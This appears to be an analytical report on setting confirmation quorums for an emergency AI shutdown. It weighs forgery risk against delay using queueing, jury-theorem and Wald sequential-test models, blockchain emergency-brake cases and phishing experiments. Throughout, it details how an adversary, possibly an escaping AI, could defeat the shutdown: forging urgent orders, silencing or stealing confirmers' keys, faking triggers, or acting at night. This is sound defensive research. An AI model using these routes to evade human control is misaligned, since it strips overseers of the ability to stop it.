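The exponential model also allows instant replies, which a coalition shouldn't want. In *Minimizing Latency for Secure Coded Computing Using Secret Sharing via Staircase Codes*, Bitar, Parag and El Rouayheb (2018) studied the wait for the fastest k of n computers holding secret shares, and added a fixed minimum to every reply time. If reading an order properly takes at least five minutes, and the 20 minutes come on top of that, every wait in the table grows by five minutes. The proportional increase is smallest where the threshold is high, because those waits are already the longest.

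Some confirmers will never reply. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, used the binomial formula to calculate how often enough machines are working to make a decision. If seven machines each fail 8% of the time, at least four are working 99.88% of the time. By the same formula, if seven confirmers are each unreachable 8% of the time, a 7-of-7 quorum would fail for 44% of genuine orders.

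### One deception that fools everyone

The figures in the forgery column are valid only if the confirmers make mistakes independently. In a common-cause failure, a single fault or deception, such as a convincing fake server log that all seven read, defeats many confirmers at once. Thieves have used such deceptions against accounts protected by quorums.

Suppose a single deception fools every confirmer 2% of the time, and in the other 98% each confirmer errs independently with probability 0.1. The risk is then 0.02 + 0.98·P(X ≥ k). This is 2.3% at k = 4, more than eight times the earlier figure, and still 2.0% at k = 7. Moving from four confirmations to seven would add almost 37 minutes to the average wait and remove about a quarter of a percentage point of risk. Giving the confirmers separate sources of evidence would probably reduce the risk more.

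Frank and colleagues calculated their figures as if machines failed independently, but they point out that real faults cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities. Seven confirmers with the same model of phone would have this problem too.

People may also become less independent just because they know that somebody else is checking. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to find rare letters hidden in images that resembled mammograms. In the first experiment, the members of a pair could not see each other's results. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two independent people who each find 40% should find about 64% between them, but the members of the pairs did somewhat better individually than the people working alone. At their detection rates, two independent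 people should find about 73%, so the pairs did roughly as well as independent checkers would.

In the second experiment, the second person saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but that Cymek had scripted to be highly reliable. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but when the script stopped marking targets, they found about as many as people working alone. An earlier study that Cymek describes found a large drop in effort when the second person also had other tasks. The evidence that seeing a partner's work makes people less careful is therefore fairly weak, but hiding approvals from the other confirmers has no drawback, so a coalition might as well do it. Approvals can't be hidden in the ordered mode in Schrock's draft, because each one builds on the one before.

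### Silenced and stolen confirmers

An adversary can delay a genuine order without fooling anyone by silencing confirmers, for example by jamming their phones. If it silences one of the seven, the average wait for four replies rises from 15.2 to 19.0 minutes. Silencing two raises the wait to 25.7 minutes. Silencing three raises it to 41.7 minutes because all four remaining confirmers must then reply, and silencing a fourth blocks the order.

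| Threshold k | Forgery risk if one deception fools everybody 2% of the time | Average wait in minutes with three confirmers silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 17% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 21.7 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 41.7 |
| 5 | 2.0% | never |
| 6 | 2.0% | never |
| 7 | 2.0% | never |

With these numbers, thresholds above four look poor. They add almost no protection against a shared deception, and they let an adversary who can silence three people block every order. The choice between three and four is much closer, because the fourth confirmation halves the forgery risk but adds 20 minutes.

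Many confirmers can also fail to respond at the same time without any attack. *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games* (Lamamri, David and colleagues, 2025) describes alert tests at a hospital near Paris before the 2024 Olympics. More than 80% of the doctors in the messaging group responded by day, but only 3% responded at night, because they had silenced their phones. If seven confirmers responded independently at those rates, at least four would respond to about 97% of daytime orders but to only one night-time order in 38,000. An average over the whole day would hide this difference, and the adversary can choose to act at night. Confirmers in widely separated time zones would help, as would a device that can ring when the phone is on silent.

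Stealing a confirmer's key is worse than silencing its owner. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) distinguishes keys the owner has lost, leaked keys that both the owner and an attacker hold, and stolen keys that only the attacker holds. A stolen key adds an approval to every forged order and removes one from every genuine order. An adversary with three stolen keys under a 4-of-7 quorum has to fool only one of the other four confirmers. With p = 0.1, it would succeed 34% of the time. A genuine order would need approval from all four and take 41.7 minutes.

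The coalition doesn't have to treat all confirmers alike. Frank and colleagues found that a seven-machine system gains little from making three of its machines more reliable unless every quorum must include at least one of them. Suppose three of the coalition's confirmers are experts who approve a forgery only 1% of the time, while the other four still do so 10% of the time. The risk of forgery at k = 4 is then 0.022%. Requiring at least one expert among the four cuts it to 0.012% and adds only about 11 seconds to the average wait, because the first four replies rarely all come from non-experts. But the adversary could then block an order by silencing just the three experts.

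### Why a majority can be the wrong quorum

So far we have assumed that every confirmer who replies to a genuine order approves it. But careful people will reject some genuine orders, so each confirmer has two error rates, one for approving forged orders and one for rejecting genuine ones. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) show in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that a majority vote can be a bad rule when confirmers make both kinds of error.

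Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual argument for majority voting. It holds that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The theorem gives each voter a single accuracy, as if people were equally good at recognising real threats and false alarms.

If confirmers approve 40% of genuine orders and 10% of forged ones, and half the orders are genuine, each confirmer is right 65% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem then predicts that a majority vote of a large group will almost always be right. But only about 40% of a large group will approve a genuine order, which is not a majority. The group therefore rejects every order and is right half the time, less often than one confirmer deciding alone.

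Marshall and colleagues' remedy is to set the quorum, as a share of the group, between the two approval rates, here 10% and 40%. With 70 such confirmers, a quorum of 20 would pass about 98% of genuine orders and one forgery in 90,000. A majority quorum of 36 would pass less than 4% of genuine orders.

The remedy is less dependable in small groups. With seven confirmers, k = 2 is 29% of the group, which is inside the range, but it passes 15% of forgeries, more than a single confirmer would. A threshold of k = 3 is 43%, just outside the range, yet it makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single confirmer, passing 58% of genuine orders and 2.6% of forgeries. A coalition of seven should therefore calculate the best quorum exactly, which Marshall and colleagues acknowledge would benefit small groups.

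Their most surprising result is that a group can need a quorum below half when false alarms are very harmful. In one of their simulations, the threat is present 70% of the time, but a false alarm is ten times as harmful as a miss. Voters who weigh these harms sensibly seldom raise the alarm, so a majority vote in a large group almost never does, and it is right only 30% of the time. A quorum of 3.5% brings the group's accuracy close to 100%. The voters have already allowed for the harm of false alarms in their own decisions, and requiring a majority allows for it a second time.

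A wrongful shutdown is harmful, and a coalition's confirmers will know that. If the coalition tells them to approve only when nearly certain and also sets a high threshold, it may be unable to act, so it has to choose the two together. The model assumes independent judgements and fixed error rates, but an adversary can keep improving its forgery. A quorum of 3.5% would also let a few stolen keys trigger a shutdown.

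### A formula for the best threshold

In *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, Ray and Saraswathi (2025) try to calculate how many of an owner's keys should be required to spend bitcoin. Requiring more keys protects against theft but may lock the owner out, much as requiring more confirmations may stop a coalition from confirming a genuine order.

Their model describes the threshold only by the share τ = k/n. Let U be the chance that the owner can produce enough signatures and A the chance that an attacker can, and assume that the two are independent. If the owner can't, the whole value V is lost. If both can, a coin toss decides who gets the money. The expected loss is therefore

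V(1 − U) + (V/2)·U·A.

Ray and Saraswathi assume that U = 1 − (a/2)τ² and A = 1 − (b/2)τ². A higher a means that raising the threshold locks the owner out more quickly, and a higher b means that it shuts out the attacker more quickly. The loss is smallest where abτ² = b − a, which gives

τ* = √((b − a)/ab).

The best threshold rises when b rises or a falls. Ray and Saraswathi conclude that better security permits a higher threshold, as does easier access for the owner. Someone who moves their keys into a safe should therefore require more signatures, though one might expect them to need fewer. They explain that safer keys reduce the expected loss, so a high threshold has less of a downside.

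The security result seems to depend on the choice of curves. Suppose instead that there are seven separate keys, each available to the owner with probability 90% and to the attacker with probability 10%. With binomial probabilities in the same loss formula, the best threshold is four. If better security cuts the attacker's chance of getting each key to 1%, the best threshold falls to three, because two or three stolen keys are now so unlikely that locking out the owner is the bigger danger. If the owner's access to each key improves to 99% instead, the best threshold rises to five. The result about access therefore still holds, but the result about security reverses. A coalition that trains its confirmers to spot forgeries should probably consider lowering k, which would also gain it some speed.

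The curves also give odd results at high thresholds. One of Ray and Saraswathi's examples has a = 1 and b = 2.5, which gives τ* = 0.77, or between five and six keys out of seven. At that threshold the owner expects to lose 39% of the money, which is hardly a sensible way to store it. If all seven signatures were required, A would be −25%, but a probability can't be negative.

If quorums are compared only by the share k/n, 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 count as the same scheme. Ray and Saraswathi say the two may differ in practice and leave the question to future research, but the difference is large. With p = 0.1 and m = 20 minutes, a forgery passes a 2-of-3 quorum 2.8% of the time and a 4-of-6 quorum 0.13% of the time, while the average waits are 16.7 and 19.0 minutes. A forgery is therefore about 22 times less likely to pass the larger group, which takes a little over two minutes longer. An adversary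 must also silence three people instead of two to block an order. A shared deception would remove much of this advantage. If one deception fools everybody 2% of the time, the forgery risks rise to 4.7% and 2.1%.

Eyal's model shows that adding keys does not always make a scheme safer. If a thief takes each key with probability 10%, and nothing else goes wrong, a 2-of-3 scheme fails 2.8% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a 4-of-6 scheme fails 1.6% of the time and a 3-of-5 scheme, with one key fewer, only 0.9%. Eyal found that when theft is the only danger, adding one key to an odd number of keys brings no improvement.

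Three other assumptions fit a coalition poorly. Ray and Saraswathi treat theft and lockout as equally harmful, but a wrongful shutdown may do much more or less harm than a missed one. They also treat the owner's access and the attacker's as independent, but an AI that steals a confirmer's key may well lock that person out at the same time. Finally, their model leaves out waiting time, so an approval after three hours counts the same as one after three minutes.

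An extension of Ray and Saraswathi's model lets the threshold change over the years. If owner and attacker both lose access to keys as time passes, the best threshold falls, so a company might require two of three executives at first and any one of them after a year. If a coalition dropped its threshold from 5-of-7 to 3-of-7 within minutes because replies were slow, an adversary could lower the threshold by silencing people. In a crisis of this kind, the model's best threshold would instead rise over time, as it does when the attacker gains access faster than the owner loses it.

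## When waiting for confirmation costs more than acting without it

Ray and Saraswathi, like Marshall and colleagues, model the choice of threshold without counting the harm of delay. A coalition facing a fast adversary has to estimate the harm from each minute of delay and weigh it against the harm of obeying a forged order. With fixed numbers, the calculation is short and gives a clear answer, but the adversary can change some of the numbers.

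### The expected loss at each threshold

Let g be the chance that an order is genuine, F the cost of carrying out a forged one, and D the damage for each minute that a genuine order waits. If P_false(k) is the chance that a forgery gets k approvals and T(k) is the average wait for them, the expected loss is

L(k) = (1 − g)·P_false(k)·F + g·D·T(k).

The formula leaves out the harm a genuine shutdown does to bystanders, because the coalition accepts that harm whichever threshold it picks. Acting at once means k = 0. Every forgery then succeeds and nobody waits, so the loss is (1 − g)·F.

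A further confirmation is worth having if the forgeries it stops would cost more than the minutes it takes:

(1 − g)·[P_false(k − 1) − P_false(k)]·F > g·D·[T(k) − T(k − 1)].

The kth confirmation stops only the forgeries that would have got exactly k − 1 approvals, which have probability P(X = k − 1). By the earlier waiting formula, it adds m/(n − k + 1) minutes on average, where m is the mean reply time. The coalition should therefore wait for it as long as

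D < ((1 − g)/g)·F·P(X = k − 1)·(n − k + 1)/m.

The seven confirmers in the earlier waiting-time table each approve 10% of forgeries and reply in 20 minutes on average. If g = 0.5 and F = 1,000, in the same units as D, the first confirmation is worth waiting for when D is below 167, the second below 112, the third below 31, the fourth below 4.6 and the fifth below 0.38. This section's table gives the expected losses, and its last column covers a case where most orders are forged.

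| Threshold k | g = 0.5, D = 1 | g = 0.5, D = 10 | g = 0.5, D = 100 | g = 0.05, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (act at once) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 950 |
| 1 | 262 | 275 | 404 | 638 |
| 2 | 78 | 106 | **384** | **452** |
| 3 | 18 | **64** | 522 | 534 |
| 4 | **9** | 77 | 761 | 762 |
| 5 | 11 | 109 | 1,093 | 1,093 |

At even odds, the best threshold is four when D = 1, three when D = 10 and two when D = 100. When D is above about 167, acting immediately is better than waiting for any confirmation.

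Nobody will know D precisely, but this matters less when damage is slow. If a coalition estimates D at 10 and is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the right number of confirmations is three or four. If it estimates D at 100 and is wrong by the same factor, the right number could be two, one or none.

Judging each added confirmation separately can also mislead if confirmers are easy to fool. Suppose they approve 20% of forgeries and D is 80. L(1) is 509, slightly more than the 500 for acting at once, but L(2) is only 459. It is safer to calculate L(k) for every k.

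### How long the coalition can afford to wait

The affordable delay is the longest that confirmation can take before waiting is expected to do more harm than acting without it. Setting L(k) equal to (1 − g)·F gives

affordable delay = ((1 − g)/g)·(F/D)·(1 − P_false(k)).

With even odds and D = 10, waiting for three confirmations is worthwhile if it takes less than 97 minutes, far longer than the average wait of 10.2 minutes. With D = 100, the limit is 9.7 minutes, so three confirmations are slightly worse than none. The limit also falls as confidence in the order rises. With g = 0.9 and D = 10, it is only 11 minutes for three confirmations.

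The formula assumes that every minute of delay does the same damage. But an AI that needs 30 minutes to copy itself elsewhere may do little harm until it finishes, and shutting it down after that is useless. The average wait then matters less than the chance of missing the deadline, which is 0.8% for three confirmations and 4.8% for four. If missing it causes a loss of 10,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the expected loss is 51 with three confirmations and 243 with four. The fourth confirmation adds only five minutes on average, but when people are slow, waiting for it misses the deadline too often.

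### The cost of refusing

A coalition can also decide to do nothing. The expected loss is then g·M, where M is the damage from never carrying out a genuine order, minus the harm the shutdown itself would have done. If M is 10,000 and the order is as likely to be genuine as forged, refusing has an expected loss of 5,000, ten times that of acting at once. Without any confirmations, refusing is better than acting only when g is below F/(F + M), or about 9%.

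Refusing an order is rarely the best choice if the confirmers can still answer, because waiting costs little when the order is almost certainly forged. At g = 0.01 and D = 10, refusing costs 100, while waiting for five approvals costs about 2.

If a quorum never forms, the effect is the same as a refusal, even though nobody decided to refuse. With M = 10,000 and even odds, the earlier 7-of-7 quorum, which failed for 44% of genuine orders, would lose about 2,200 this way.

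### What Wald's test adds

Refusals don't affect the result under a plain quorum. With a 4-of-7 quorum, a forged order passes once four people approve it, even if the first three to reply rejected it.

L(k) is based on the assumption that confirmers approve every genuine order, in which case a single refusal proves forgery. If the operators stop at the first refusal, a forgery passes only when the first k replies are all approvals, which has probability pᵏ. The wait for a genuine order stays the same. At D = 100 and even odds, following the first reply is then the best choice, with an expected loss of 193 instead of 384. But under this rule, one stolen key or one overcautious person could block a genuine order.

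Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes a way to weigh mixed evidence as it arrives. Suppose confirmers approve 80% of genuine orders and 10% of forged ones. Each approval multiplies the odds that the order is genuine by 8 (80/10), and each refusal multiplies them by 2/9 (20/90). Starting from even odds, two approvals raise them to 64 to 1, and a refusal then lowers them to about 14 to 1. The operators act when the odds reach an upper limit, reject the order when they fall to a lower limit, and otherwise wait for another reply.

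The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) show that with an upper limit of B, the chance of accepting a forgery is at most 1/B. If B is 500, three approvals in a row are enough, or four if one person refuses. The test would settle how much weight to give a refusal, which Schrock's draft leaves to whoever receives the order. With only seven people, however, the test may end without an answer. Four approvals and three refusals give odds of 45 to 1, which is below the limit, though a 4-of-7 quorum would accept the order.

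In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948), Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof requires independent observations with known probabilities, so if the same deception affected all seven confirmers, the calculated odds would be far too high.

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* covers a later version of the problem, which assigns losses L₀ and L₁ to the two errors and a cost c to each observation. It shows that observing is never worthwhile once c reaches L₀L₁/(L₀ + L₁), which is 909 for losses of 10,000 and 1,000. In this version, an observation costs the same whichever hypothesis is true, but delay hurts the coalition only if the order is genuine. If waiting for a reply would cause 1,200 of damage to the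 coalition when the order is genuine, the wait is over the limit. But when the probability of a genuine order is g = 0.05, the expected damage is only 60, and the reply may well be worth waiting for.

According to the lecture notes, the cost of earlier observations is already lost, so it should not affect whether to make another. Likewise, a coalition that has waited 40 minutes should consider only whether the next reply is worth the next wait, and should not lower the threshold out of frustration. Similarly, in Ray and Saraswathi's model, an owner who gradually loses access to keys has no reason to change the threshold unless the attacker's access also changes.

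Low thresholds favour whoever answers fastest. Dandach, Carli and Bullo (2010), in *Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation*, studied groups whose members each gather evidence until they reach a verdict, with the group deciding once q members agree. If q is 1, a large group decides at the earliest moment any member could reach a verdict, so its accuracy depends on how reliable verdicts are at that moment, and they may be very unreliable. With a majority rule and sufficiently accurate members, errors fall exponentially as the group grows, while the decision time levels off. L(k) treats quick and slow approvals as equally reliable, so it probably makes thresholds of one or two look better than they are.

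### How an adversary exploits the rule

If the coalition tells its operators to act at once whenever an order states damage above 167 a minute, a forger can exploit the rule by stating a high figure, because the operators may learn D only from the order. At D = 1,000 and even odds, for example, the loss is 500 from acting at once and 1,689 from waiting for a single approval, so a forged order that states this figure would make acting at once look better.

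Forgers will therefore mark their orders urgent. If they send 19 for every genuine urgent order, g falls to 0.05. The expected loss is then 950 from acting at once and 452 from waiting for two approvals. Acting at once stops being the best choice when forged urgent orders outnumber genuine ones by about six to one.

If the coalition then restores its checks, forgers may give up, and skipping the checks will seem sensible again. The coalition should therefore choose its rule using the g it expects once the adversary knows the rule. An AI adversary might never give up, because sending another message takes it almost no effort.

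Technology companies have faced this problem with emergency data requests. SecurityWeek's *FBI Warns US Organizations of Fake Emergency Data Requests Made by Cybercriminals* describes these as a way for police to get customer information when there is no time for a subpoena. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals were increasingly sending such requests from hacked government email accounts. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, reported that the British financial company Revolut gave customer data to fraudsters who sent requests from a real government agency's domain. Criminals also use hacked police accounts to send unauthorised subpoenas, so the ordinary route is vulnerable too (Krebs on Security, 2024).

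An emergency voting procedure with a high threshold is still unsafe if an attacker can meet that threshold briefly. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency protocol governed by its token holders, had an emergency function that let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately. According to *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on organisations governed this way, an attacker in April 2022 borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, a type of loan that is repaid within the same transaction. The loan gave the attacker enough votes to pass a malicious proposal, which caused about $182 million of damage.

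A slow rule without exceptions rewards stalling instead. The adversary gains D for every minute it keeps confirmers busy or offline, and if it knows the threshold, it knows how many people to silence. Stalling can also help a forger. At D = 100 and even odds, silencing three of the seven confirmers raises the expected loss under a two-approval rule from 384 to 658, which is more than the 500 for acting at once. A coalition that recalculated during the crisis would then skip its checks and act on the forged order.

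### Elem and Talmon's cost formula

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, propose a similar formula for the emergency brakes built into many blockchain systems. For a mechanism m and possible incidents h,

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h]·(Time(m)·DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m)).

Time multiplied by DamageRate corresponds to D·T. BlastRate is the one-time disruption from using the brake. CentralizationCost is the ongoing burden of giving someone that power, which users bear even if no incident happens.

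L(k) has no term for standing cost, and a coalition probably needs one. For example, a hospital might avoid a data centre where any two of seven strangers can cut the power. If an incident with D = 100 has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, a quorum that takes 45 minutes longer than a single keyholder adds 450 to the expected annual cost. The quorum is worth the delay if it lowers the annual standing cost by more than 450.

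The formula has no separate term for forgery. It assumes that every intervention answers a real incident, so the risk of a false one can enter only through CentralizationCost. Elem and Talmon estimate this term from a system's market value, a discount, and the tone of online posts about interventions. A popular mechanism therefore gets a lower CentralizationCost, though popularity doesn't make its keys harder to steal. The formula also fixes the probability of each incident, so it cannot represent an adversary who responds to the choice of mechanism.

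BlastRate is a doubtful fit too. Elem and Talmon argue that a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause, and they suggest estimating BlastRate from one minute's share of daily trading volume. For a hospital running on backup batteries, the third hour could be much worse than the first. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that BlastRate and CentralizationCost are aids to thinking that designers cannot measure with much confidence. The same is true of F and D.

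In their data, fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents in which an emergency brake could have applied caused about 80% of the losses. If the harm from AI escapes is similarly concentrated, a threshold suited to the typical escape would be too slow for the few that do the most harm.

### Ways to avoid a single rule

A coalition can require fewer approvals for steps it can undo than for steps it can't. Suppose a forged order to pause the machines causes a loss of 50, while a forged order to cut the power causes a loss of 1,000. At D = 10 and even odds, pausing at once has an expected loss of 25. If the pause stops the damage, waiting for four approvals before cutting the power adds only about 1.4. The total expected loss is then about 26, compared with 64 for the best single threshold.

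Some blockchain systems already require less confirmation for some actions than for others. Elem and Talmon describe Liqwid, a lending protocol where one signature can halt some market functions, and a separate group can also order a pause with four signatures. After a theft on the Sui network in May 2025, validators froze $162 million before a vote authorised its recovery. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) describes a system where spending from the treasury needs approval from two groups of voters, while a major software change needs approval from three.

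Quorum thresholds protect only when voting power is divided among several voters. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined organisations that vote with blockchain tokens and found that in about two thirds of those with a measurable quorum, the largest delegate could meet it alone. The equivalent for a coalition is one person or machine controlling several confirmers' keys.

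The more serious weakness is that a pause may not stop the attacker. On the Sonic network, operators froze an attacker's address within two hours, but the attacker moved 78.5% of the funds by signing permissions for another address. Twenty false pauses would also do as much damage as one forged shutdown. The lending system Sky abandoned its emergency shutdown, which was irreversible. Elem and Talmon cite the risk that someone would trigger it maliciously and the difficulty of unwinding the system afterwards.

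**Approval in advance** moves the delay to a time when waiting does no harm. The seven could meet in January and sign an order to disconnect one named site if two independent sensors report the same specific event before the end of March. If an adversary can fake that trigger 5% of the time, the expected loss at even odds and F = 1,000 is 25, with no wait. The operators then depend on the sensors instead of the confirmers, and an AI that learns the conditions can fake them or avoid meeting them. Expiry limits the damage from a stolen order but can leave the coalition unprotected. When an attacker hit the Balancer exchange in November 2025, its team could pause newer pools but not older ones, for which the power to pause had expired. Elem and Talmon recommend letting such powers expire only after the system has met explicit security goals.

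The operators could also shut the machines down immediately and restart them unless a quorum confirms the order within, say, 30 minutes. This limits the harm from a forgery without delaying a genuine order. But under a 4-of-7 quorum with the same reply times, about 5% of genuine shutdowns would lapse simply because confirmers replied too slowly. If the adversary silenced three confirmers, 64% would lapse, and silencing a fourth would guarantee a restart. Keeping the machines off until a quorum orders a restart would prevent these lapses, but a forged shutdown would then last as long as the confirmers were unreachable.

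A timelock with a veto is often a poor substitute for another approval. Suppose operators wait 15 minutes after two approvals, and someone catches 80% of the forgeries in that time. A third approval would stop 83% of them and take four minutes on average. The timelock makes more sense if the person with the veto sees different evidence from the approvers, because a third approver may fall for the same deception as the first two. The timelock also has to cover every route to the same action. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes the blockchain project UPCX, which delayed withdrawals by 72 hours and governance proposals by seven days but put no delay on administrative functions. An attacker who gained administrative access removed the safeguards.

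Duty rosters seem the most useful remedy because they shorten the wait without removing any checks. If confirmers on shift reply in two minutes on average instead of 20, the expected loss at D = 100 and even odds falls from 384 to 64, and the best threshold rises from two to three. Even if hurrying made them approve 20% of forgeries instead of 10%, the expected loss with four approvals would be only 93. The main drawback is that keeping seven confirmers on duty at all times takes about 30 people working 40-hour weeks, all of whom the coalition has to enrol and train. A shift that sits in one room and watches the same screens is also easier to deceive all at once than seven people in different cities.

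## Experiments on urgency, judgement and group thresholds

The calculations in the last section assumed that a confirmer approves 10% of forged orders, or 20% when hurrying. Experiments in which ordinary people sort fraudulent messages from genuine ones suggest that 10% is optimistic for people without training, and that a deadline makes judgement worse, though usually not by much. It is much less clear whether urgent wording has the same effect as a real deadline.

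### Judging against the clock

Several of these experiments measure judgement with a score called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates skill from general suspicion. Researchers take the share of frauds and the share of genuine messages that a person flags as fraudulent, convert each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, and subtract the second from the first. Someone who flags 84% of frauds and 16% of genuine messages gets 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone who flags 84% of both gets 0, because that person is suspicious but cannot tell the two apart. A coalition needs confirmers with a high d′, since people who are merely suspicious will also block genuine orders.

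Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, recruited 170 people through the Chinese messaging service WeChat and showed them 16 online situations, half of them fraudulent. One group of 85 had no time limit. For the other group, the limit for each situation was the first group's average time, rounded up, so a situation that averaged 36 seconds had a limit of 40. Average d′ was 2.49 without a limit and 1.70 with one.

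These scores probably overstate how well both groups did. Lyu and colleagues also report an average d′ of 1.22 for frauds that promise a gain and 0.88 for frauds that threaten a loss. These add up to 2.1, which is also roughly the average of the two groups' overall scores, so the overall score seems to be the sum of the scores for the two kinds. If so, d′ on the usual scale fell from about 1.25 to 0.85. For someone with no bias towards either answer, that is a fall from 73% correct to 66%.

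The time limit made a clear difference only for frauds that threatened a loss, such as a fake police officer who says that the victim will be arrested unless they move their money to a "safe account". Lyu and colleagues suggest that people quickly recognise offers of easy money as fraud but take longer to see through threats. This is a problem for a coalition, because an order to cut the power before an AI escapes also threatens a loss.

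The experiment has some weaknesses. Each participant saw only four frauds of each kind, and Lyu and colleagues describe their rating scale as running one way in one place and the opposite way in another. The time limits depended on the first group's answers, so the two groups presumably took part one after the other and may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

An earlier British experiment found a smaller effect. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 university students and staff to sort 36 emails, half of them phishing (messages that imitate a trusted sender to get information or access). Some participants had five minutes for all 36, or about eight seconds per email. The others worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes. Average d′ was 1.19 without the limit and 1.00 with it, equivalent to 72% and 69% correct for someone with no bias toward either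 answer.

The participants' basic level of skill is more worrying than the effect of the deadline. On average they mistook a third of the phishing emails for genuine ones, and only one person caught all 18. Seven independent confirmers with the same error rate would let about 17% of forgeries through a 4-of-7 quorum, compared with 0.27% if each approved one forgery in ten. The most successful fakes imitated FedEx, Amazon and PayPal with proper logos and formatting, and an AI could easily get the formatting right. Two genuine emails looked so amateurish that most people rejected them.

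These results also allow a rough check on the assumption that hurrying doubles a confirmer's error rate. Suppose a confirmer normally approves 10% of forgeries, and a deadline lowers d′ by as much as it did for Jones and colleagues. If the lost skill shows up equally in both kinds of mistake, the confirmer would approve about 12%. If all of the 0.79 that Lyu and colleagues measured came from frauds that threatened a loss, the confirmer would approve about 19% of such frauds. Doubling is therefore pessimistic but not absurd. A 4-of-7 quorum would magnify the change, raising the forgery risk from 0.27% to 0.5% in the first case and to 2.7% in the second.

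Choosing confirmers by personality or thinking style would not help much. Jones and colleagues gave some participants three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, to see who stops to reflect. Puzzle scores correlated with d′ at 0.26, so they account for only about 7% of the differences in d′ between people.

In a field study of 133 employees in a university's finance division, workgroups under more time pressure were more likely to fall for simulated phishing. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) describe the study in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, in an appendix that summarises earlier phishing research. Time pressure was not randomly assigned, so the busier groups may have differed in other ways.

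### Urgent wording

The effect of urgent wording is a separate question from the effect of a time limit, because a careful reader who is told to reply within ten minutes can still take twenty. The evidence on urgent wording conflicts.

The largest effect comes from a survey in Pakistan. Bukhsh, Daneva and van Sinderen (2025), in *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan*, asked 164 people recruited through social media to classify 28 phishing emails and 15 genuine ones. Participants mistook phishing emails for genuine ones 69.5% of the time when the wording was urgent and 52.9% of the time when it was not.

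That gap is weak evidence. Judging by the numbers of answers, 23 of the phishing emails were urgent and only five were not. If one of those five had been so crude that it fooled nobody, the other four would have averaged 66%, and most of the gap would disappear. The cues also overlapped, so an urgent email might also invoke authority. Bukhsh and colleagues also relied on Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of answers, not their averages.

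People disagree about whether urgency makes a message more or less believable. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had the language model GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 American workers, using details the workers had supplied about their jobs. The workers then explained what had made the most and least convincing emails seem real or fake. They mentioned urgency 82 times, 43 as a reason to believe an email and 39 as a reason to doubt it. One said that a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking", while another asked, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?" Francia and colleagues did not deliberately vary urgency, and the workers knew that every email was a simulation, so the study shows how people reason about urgency but not what they would do.

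Field tests on real inboxes avoid that problem. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group. About 5% of the emails led to an unsafe action, such as clicking a link. Neither urgency nor authority was detectably related to these failures. Emails that appealed for help or seemed to come from inside the company succeeded slightly more often than average. The most successful email, which had no urgent wording, said that a colleague had mentioned the recipient in the company's task-tracking software. It fooled 36% of the people who received it, but it went to only two of the 30 groups of employees.

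Earlier field experiments disagree about the effect of appealing to authority. Two conflicting studies appear in the appendix by Hydari and colleagues, which is a set of summaries rather than a systematic review. In 2014, Wright and colleagues sent each of 2,624 students one of 64 versions of an email that asked for their passwords. An appeal to authority made students less likely to comply, while a claim that something was scarce made them more likely to. In 2018, Williams and colleagues analysed nine simulated emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public body, and found that authority and urgency both increased clicking, with authority having the stronger effect.

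The student experiment isolates the effect of authority better because the versions were assigned at random. The British study used only nine emails, so its result could be largely due to other things those emails had in common. But employees are used to following a boss's instructions, which makes them more like a coalition's members than students are. Authority may well affect employees and students differently.

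How well a message fits the reader's circumstances seems to matter more than its tone. Hydari and colleagues also summarise an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates, in which a threat to their course registration got 37% to click, compared with an average of 13% across all versions. The workers in Francia's study said they would open the link in 32% of emails that mentioned only their workplace, and in 43% when the model also had their name, job, duties, a colleague and a project. An AI that has read a confirmer's email could supply all these details.

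Better personal details also reduced reporting. Among workers who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% to 28%, and the share who would simply have deleted it rose from 14% to 20%. A confirmer who deletes a forged order without reporting it is safe from it, but the other six get no warning, so the coalition should make reporting an order as easy as ignoring it.

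The clearest warning sign in Francia and colleagues' study was a message arriving through the wrong channel. Workers mentioned the channel 62 times, and 58 of those comments gave it as a reason for doubt, for example because a colleague would normally have called or used a chat program. A coalition can agree on one channel for orders and treat any order that arrives another way as false until a signature proves it genuine.

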